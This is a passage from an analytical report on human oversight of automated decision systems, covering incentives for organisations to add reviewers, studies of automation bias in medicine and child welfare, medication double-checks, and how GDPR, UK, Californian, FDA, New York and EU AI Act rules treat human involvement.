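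With the original figures, the organisation would prefer withdrawal to review only if it bore more than 36% of the loss. Review would leave everyone together better off only if it caught more than 82% of the errors. Real organisations rarely know these quantities so precisely, and the results change if errors are rarer or less costly. An organisation that never thought about blame would still make the same choice at *s* = 0.2 because it counted only its own costs, so the conflict does not depend on bad intentions.

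### Liability, care and motive

Adding a reviewer does not always protect an organisation in court. On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447. The companies had blamed pilot error, but the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding some careless errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). At the appeal, prosecutors focused on alleged failures inside the companies, including poor training and not following up earlier sensor problems.

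But the penalty was small. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of either company's revenue. The verdict came almost 17 years after the crash, and both companies said they would appeal. In the model's terms, the fine barely raises *s*, although damage to a company's reputation could raise it more. Citigroup's fines for its mistaken order were larger, totalling more than £61 million.

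Changes in the law could weaken the incentive, because a company gains less from having a reviewer to blame if it must pay whether or not the reviewer was careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI causes harm, discusses treating an AI system like an employee. A company would then be liable for the system's mistakes as it is for a worker's, and could not avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Another approach is strict product liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The EU applies this to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

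Making a named person responsible can also improve care. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, a clinician worried about the liability of being the last person to ask a high-risk patient about suicide, and connected it with making the right decision and recording the reasons. Such a record can help the next clinician, though it can also serve mainly to protect the person who writes it. Another clinician thought the liability would be smaller if a whole care team had access to the prediction and made sure someone followed up.

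These interviews do not show that liability led to better results for patients. Liability is more likely to improve results when the responsible person has the power to act. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone responsible for the safety of the whole system and setting conditions under which the organisation must stop using it. That person could ask for a limit on what the system may do, whereas a reviewer with a queue of cases usually cannot.

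The claim that organisations add supervision to protect themselves is weakest in its evidence about motive. Elish leaves open whether organisations create moral crumple zones on purpose. Green documents what police chiefs and vendors said after a failure, but a company that blames an operator afterwards did not necessarily hire the operator to take the blame. Managers may believe that review works, or they may add it because the law treats a decision differently once a person is involved.

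### Telling blame-shifting from cost-saving

An organisation that only wanted to save money would also rush its reviewers, so rushing them is not good evidence of blame-shifting. Whether it checks that they catch errors is more revealing. An organisation trying to save money should want to know this if it bears part of the losses, since a reviewer who catches nothing wastes money. One that wanted someone to blame would not need to know, and might prefer not to have a record. If its tests showed that reviewers missed most planted errors and it kept them anyway, saving money would be a poor explanation, unless the few errors they caught were expensive enough to justify their wages.

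If a limit would have cost less than review and blocked few correct outputs, saving money alone does not explain why an organisation chose review. But the organisation may have been careless rather than looking for someone to blame. Citigroup's delay in extending its New York block to London, for example, looks more like neglect than a plan to blame traders.

Contracts and internal papers could provide more direct evidence. A contract might require the customer to have a person approve each output and exclude the supplier's liability for approved outputs. Minutes might show that managers rejected a limit because it would make the organisation responsible for the result. For American military systems, the contractor's hazard records could also help.

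Researchers could also compare companies before and after a country makes them liable for AI errors regardless of whether a reviewer was at fault. Companies that used review to catch errors would have reason to keep and improve it. If many instead dropped reviewers who had long caught almost nothing in the companies' own tests, they had probably kept those reviewers for legal protection. The comparison would be most informative where no other law required a human reviewer, since a company may otherwise keep an ineffective one just to comply.

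## Whether human supervisors catch the system's errors

Human supervision prevents harm only if the supervisor notices a wrong output and stops it. In most studies, people catch some of a system's errors and miss many. They do best when they have information about the case that the system lacks, and worst when they have good reason to trust the system.

### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a factory or a cockpit can make its human operator more important. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Most of the time the operator only watches, but when something goes wrong, they have to diagnose the fault and take over a process that is already behaving strangely.

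An operator who has to take over from an automated system may have lost the skill to do so. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the process like a novice. Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience.

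Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the staff, the staff cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her argument is weaker where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. For example, anyone who knew the girl's weight and had the reference book could have worked out in a minute that 15,000 units of dalteparin was wrong.

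### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency occurs when a supervisor stops watching an automated system closely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it happens when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A nurse with six patients may check a pump less often because it has never failed, and spend the time on the patients. This is a sensible use of her time while the pump works, but she may miss a failure.

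Automation bias occurs when a supervisor looks at the case but gives the system's advice too much weight. A doctor may order an unnecessary test because the software recommended it, or miss a tumour because the software did not flag it. A lighter workload should reduce complacency, but a doctor with plenty of time to study a scan can still defer to the software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.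 However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep software that was wrong in 30% of cases.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a good system gets worse. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, which they said had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the AI's answers themselves, so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%.

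The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Half of them also classified each sound before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. Bad advice therefore seems to have caused the decline.

There were only two possible answers, so a doctor could have scored 100% in the last set by always rejecting the AI's advice. The doctors scored 58%, which means they accepted 42% of the AI's errors. In the first set, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the doctors rejected enough correct advice to lower the result to 81%. Once the AI became less reliable, they did better than it did but worse than doctors working unaided.

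Few of the 48 participants realised that anything had changed. Afterwards, six (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. A doctor who overrides a bad answer protects that patient, but later patients remain at risk unless somebody recognises that the system is failing and reports it.

Green and others have suggested that staff should make their own decision before they see the algorithm's. The doctors who did this in the experiment were no better at resisting bad advice. In the last set they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

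Schlicker and colleagues think the doctors may have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, the doctors' confidence in their initial answers had clearly dropped by the third set, but their trust in the AI clearly dropped only in the fourth. Suppose a doctor hears a murmur and a system described as 96% accurate calls the sound normal. If that figure were true, deferring to the system would usually be right. Part of the doctors' mistake was believing the figure they were given, as a hospital's staff would believe a supplier's figure.

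The experiment was harder than most real work in some ways and easier in others. The doctors had no patient to examine and no notes to consult, and 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last set, the sound and its picture came from different recordings, which was meant as an extra clue that something was wrong but may also have confused people. On the other hand, the doctors had no ward to run, and a real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

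### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

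| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

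In one set of experiments, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people using the AI got 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, they got 81% right alone, the AI again got 73%, and people using the AI got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

This is a problem for supervision, because an organisation usually has most reason to buy a system that outperforms its staff. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so such systems are probably more common now. But average accuracy counts every error equally. A radiologist who introduces ten trivial errors and prevents one fatal one lowers the average but is still worth having. Gaube and colleagues treat catching errors as a less demanding goal than outperforming both the person and the machine, and a hospital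 may only need errors to be caught.

Later work suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. With this feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

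The difference between having feedback and not having it was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people have learned when to distrust it. However, none of the papers compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues cannot say that feedback caused the difference.

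Results from medicine look better, but they mostly cover short-term performance on a task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported benefits from combining people and AI, but few measured what happened to patients.

### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have had one nurse check another's work. Most research on this practice concerns human errors, but it shows how people check when checking is a daily routine. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

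Any benefit from double-checking may be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. That is 29% fewer errors, but a second nurse would have to check about 1,160 medications to prevent one error. The study's researchers questioned whether the difference mattered clinically.

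One reason may be that the second check is often not independent. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what answer to expect, for example from hearing the first nurse say it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Primed checks were very common, but errors were neither fewer nor less serious than when one nurse checked alone. The dose on the screen and the reassuring comment beside it had similarly primed the staff who passed the dalteparin prescription.

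Nurses also skip checks. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses that required it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available and a belief that the risk is low.

Even when staff do a check, they may skip most of its steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. They still found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted problems. They did worse on errors that required them to consult a record, and only 55% spotted a drug to which the patient had a documented allergy.

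The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. The response is fair, because only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. This also means that researchers have hardly tested independent checks, the best version of a safeguard that hospitals rely on heavily.

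### Staff who caught wrong scores

Better evidence for supervision comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child welfare software Green criticised. Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the software also showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

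A technical fault then caused the software to read certain records as zero, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the staff's decisions. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment in cases involving real children.

The staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases that had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the staff had probably recognised a real risk.

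The staff also investigated cases somewhat less often when the software had marked them as mandatory by mistake, at 57% compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. Below the highest range of scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. The recalculated score is only a prediction, though, so staff who departed from it were not necessarily wrong. They appear to have corrected individual errors without discovering the fault that caused them, much as the doctors overrode some bad advice without realising that the AI was failing.

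De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the job. The staff heard the call themselves and had time to look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, the concern Bainbridge described about the second generation of plant operators.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

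The EDPS lists 12 assumptions that organisations make about supervising automated decisions, and gives a case in which each one failed.

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in conditions it can handle | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | A medical chatbot suggested that a woman with a breast lump might have "hysteria" |
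| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong AI ratings of mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | English police officers often followed a score predicting reoffending |
| Supervisors have authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
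| Supervisors have the means to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to overrule a profiling tool |
| Explanations improve supervision | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Supervision makes up for a defective system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from Watson for Oncology |
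| Supervisors know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Supervisors are able to do the task | Uber's safety driver was watching a television programme before the fatal crash in Tempe |
| Supervisors want to prevent harm | Australian welfare staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices |

The EDPS picked these cases because they went wrong, so they do not show how often each assumption fails. Some of the people involved may well have seen that an output was wrong but faced pressure not to change it. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the tool's classifications because they feared scrutiny from above. Laboratory experiments miss this problem, because a doctor classifying heart sounds for a researcher doesn't have to argue with a manager to reject the AI's advice.

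Supervisors may also share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those advised by an AI designed to be fair were no more inclined to follow its advice than those advised by one that was not. Participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. People therefore need to agree on what an error is before they can count how many a supervisor catches.

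### What helps people catch more errors

Supervisors need information that the system's fault has not affected. The doctors who judged the heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer had an independent opinion, but when the AI disagreed they could only replay the same recording. The hotline staff could go back to the call and the county's records. On a ward, a nurse can calculate the dose independently. The EDPS similarly recommends that, for some urgent decisions, two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answers.

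Supervisors also need enough time to use the information they have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. Such approaches save time but depend on knowing the system's weaknesses, and a new fault may not follow the old pattern.

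Authority to refuse also matters, but it need not be absolute. The hotline staff had to ask a supervisor before closing a mandatory case, and they still left about a third of these cases uninvestigated. Accountability can even help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias.

Supervisors learn when to distrust a system by finding out when it was wrong. An airport screener can find out within seconds, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never hear about patients who went elsewhere. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback can hinder learning.

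Reviewers find it hardest to stay alert for errors that are rare. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, they will see an error about once every 50 working days and have little reason to expect one on any given day. Airports address this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them. If a hospital similarly planted a wrong dose in one of every 100 prescriptions, a reviewer checking 200 a day would see about two. The hospital would have to make sure that no planted dose reached a patient.

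Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice. She did not think operators could help with failures that develop within seconds, so a plant needed a reliable automatic response to these, whatever it cost. She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

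## Laws that treat a decision differently once a person is involved

Several laws require organisations that let software decide alone to take steps such as informing the people affected or commissioning an audit, and remove some or all of these requirements once a person is sufficiently involved. A reviewer may therefore be worth paying for even if they catch few errors. Limiting what the software may output seldom has the same legal effect, even if it prevents more harm.

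The rules differ in how much involvement they require and in what an organisation avoids by providing it.

| Rule | When the stricter treatment ends | What the organisation then avoids | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing | A ban with three exceptions | In force since 2018 |
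| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version | There is "meaningful human involvement" | Four safeguards, and a near-ban where the data are sensitive | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | A person understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Advance notices, opt-outs and explanations on request | In force; businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 |
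| New York City's Local Law 144 | The software's score neither outweighs every other factor nor overrules a person | A yearly bias audit, its publication and notices to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| US rules on clinical software | A clinician can independently review the basis for the advice, and the software meets three other conditions | Regulation as a medical device | Guidance revised in January 2026 |
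| Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act | The software does only minor or preparatory work | Most of the duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

### The European rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect, but recommending a film does not. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

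An organisation needs none of these exceptions if its staff make the decision themselves, which could tempt it to hire someone to approve whatever the software proposes. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that European guidelines rule this out. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

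The Dutch draft says reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant to the case, including facts that the software did not use. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision could still count as solely automated. The draft also covers workload, timing, training and authority, but it states that it is not a checklist. Following it gives an organisation a better argument but does not guarantee that a court will accept it.

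In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

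The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to an applicant with a poor score. The judgment therefore makes it harder for a bank to rely on an employee's signature when the score determines nearly every outcome. But it sets no percentage at which reliance on the score becomes strong. A lender whose staff overturn one refusal in 500 would struggle to show that they decide independently, unless it could also show that the other 499 refusals were right.

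The penalty for having no reviewer can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed those with low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022.

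According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), Uber is appealing and considers the fine disproportionate. The company says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. If so, Uber has added people where it previously had none, although its statement does not show how often they change the outcome. The case also does not settle how much review would be enough, because the authority found no human intervention at all.

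Article 22 gives organisations that buy software a reason to supply the reviewer themselves. A contract can make the supplier responsible for testing and documentation, but the organisation that makes the decision about a person still has the duty under Article 22. If it cannot alter the supplier's software, it can still assign an employee to review the output.

### Britain's lighter rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards.

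The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

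An organisation can now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rule is much stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. To let software decide whom to insure using health records, a company generally needs each applicant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. This restriction doesn't apply if a person meaningfully reviews the decisions, so organisations gain most from adding a reviewer where a wrong decision may also be especially harmful.

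For ordinary data, the law may now give organisations a reason to use fewer reviewers. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a meaningful review takes five minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 8,300 hours. If the lender automates the decisions and 2% of applicants ask for a person to intervene, it could spend half an hour on each request and need only 1,000 hours. Those reviews might also be better, because applicants can point out what the software got wrong. But people who do not realise there is an error, or who give up, get no review.

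The same Act sets different thresholds for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. Apparently, an officer who could have intervened but never did would be enough to avoid that classification, although such nominal review could fail the test that applies to a bank.

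The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building a system does not by itself count as meaningful involvement under the draft, because it happens before any real decision.

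This puts organisations that rely on limits at a disadvantage. Baum and Laux argue that people exercise control when they set the range of permitted decisions beforehand, but under the ICO's draft that would not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. For example, two lenders might use the same software to reduce customers' credit. One prevents the software from cutting anyone's credit by more than a quarter, and the other has an employee approve each cut. Only the second can argue that its decisions are not solely automated, even if the first lender's customers suffer less harm. A limit could still take a decision outside the rule if it made the effect on the customer too small to be significant.

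Employers' lawyers present human involvement as one of two options. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers to decide whether they are making automated decisions with safeguards or redesigning the process to include meaningful human involvement. Some employers seem unsure which they are doing. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

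### California and the FDA

California's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A decision falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The business then does not have to notify people before using the technology, let them opt out, or explain on request how it used the technology in their case.

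Earlier drafts would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency dropped this in 2025, which made a qualified reviewer more valuable to businesses. On paper, the agency's three conditions would exclude someone who clicks "approve" without reading. But they set no minimum review time and don't require businesses to test whether reviewers catch errors. Green wants governments to produce that kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

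How a supplier designs software that advises clinicians largely determines whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts the software if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

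A program that suggests a dose of a blood thinner could meet the last condition by showing the patient's weight, the calculation and the published dose range. A program that changes an infusion pump's rate on its own could not use this exemption, because it acts instead of advising. A supplier may therefore avoid FDA review by leaving the final step to a doctor, which is the commercial incentive Lawton and colleagues describe.

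The statute concerns what the software enables and what its supplier intends. It does not require the supplier to prove that doctors review the reasoning. A supplier can qualify with a clear explanation even if a hospital that buys the product gives its doctors only a minute per patient. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation may not help much unless doctors also find out when the advice was wrong.

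In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Previously, it expected software to offer several options to be exempt from the medical device rules. It now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors a list of poor alternatives, but it also frees more products from the rules when they give doctors only one answer to accept or reject. The guidance still excludes software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

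### Whether employers use the exemption

New York City's hiring law provides some evidence of how organisations respond to such thresholds. An employer that uses covered software to score candidates must have an independent auditor check the software for bias, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

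A small change in weighting can therefore determine whether the law applies. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and references 30%. The score outweighs each of the others, so the law applies. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts references to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can skip the audit even though the score's weight is still 40%.

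For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that each group's rate of selection or of high scores was more than four-fifths of the most successful group's. American employers often use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination.

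The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software and do not have to publish that decision. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may have concluded that its recruiters have enough influence, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The same discretion may explain the favourable audits, if employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them or withheld the results on legal advice.

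The study also cannot show that any employer added a person to escape the audit. Recruiters read applications long before the law existed, and the investigators saw only what employers published, not how they chose staff. A better test would compare how much weight employers gave the software's scores, and how often recruiters overrode them, before and after July 2023, using the same companies' offices in cities without such a law as a comparison. If the official weights fell to just below the threshold while overrides stayed the same, the employers had probably changed little except their paperwork.

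### How the EU AI Act encourages limits

The EU AI Act gives companies more reason to narrow what their software does than to add a reviewer. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including some in hiring, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not affect this classification, because adding a person does not change what the system is for.

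Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, it must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
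- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it fits one of these.

In an example from the guidelines, software scans visa applications, converts them to text and files them in fixed folders. It can qualify for the exemption if it does not evaluate or hide documents, label them "useful" or "less useful", or suggest what the official should do next. The exemption depends on these limits on the software's output, so if it recommended a decision on each application, it would lose the exemption however carefully an official reviewed its advice. The European Commission states that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

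Under the Act, a provider can use human involvement as evidence that its software's task is only preparatory. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, also contains the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list, which include how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. An industry that keeps people in charge of its software may therefore have a better chance of staying off the list.

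Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, much as employers do in New York. Some may be claiming it too readily. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) warns companies that have already ruled a system out of scope because it only ranks or filters material for a human decision, though Secure Privacy sells compliance services and so has an incentive to alarm them. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified registration but kept it mandatory. Researchers may therefore be able to count the providers that claim the exemption, which nobody can do for New York's employers.

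Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk in an order similar to that in the engineering standards. Under Article 9, they must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the remaining risks where appropriate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 14, they must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and this oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider that could feasibly remove a danger would therefore struggle to justify leaving it to a supervisor.

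Under Article 14, a system must enable its supervisors, as appropriate, to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is close to the independent double check that hospitals often fail to carry out. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration or border control, where a false match can lead to someone's detention.

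These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to the amending regulation, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities caused the compliance problems behind the changes. For another year, a European company making decisions about people must therefore consider a data protection rule it can avoid by adding a meaningful reviewer, but is not yet bound by the AI Act's requirement to reduce risks by design.

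### Pressure for meaningful involvement

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report on AI, published on 14 September 2026, that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

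Besides better review, the committee recommended prior approval for high-risk systems, an independent oversight body and a ban on some very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

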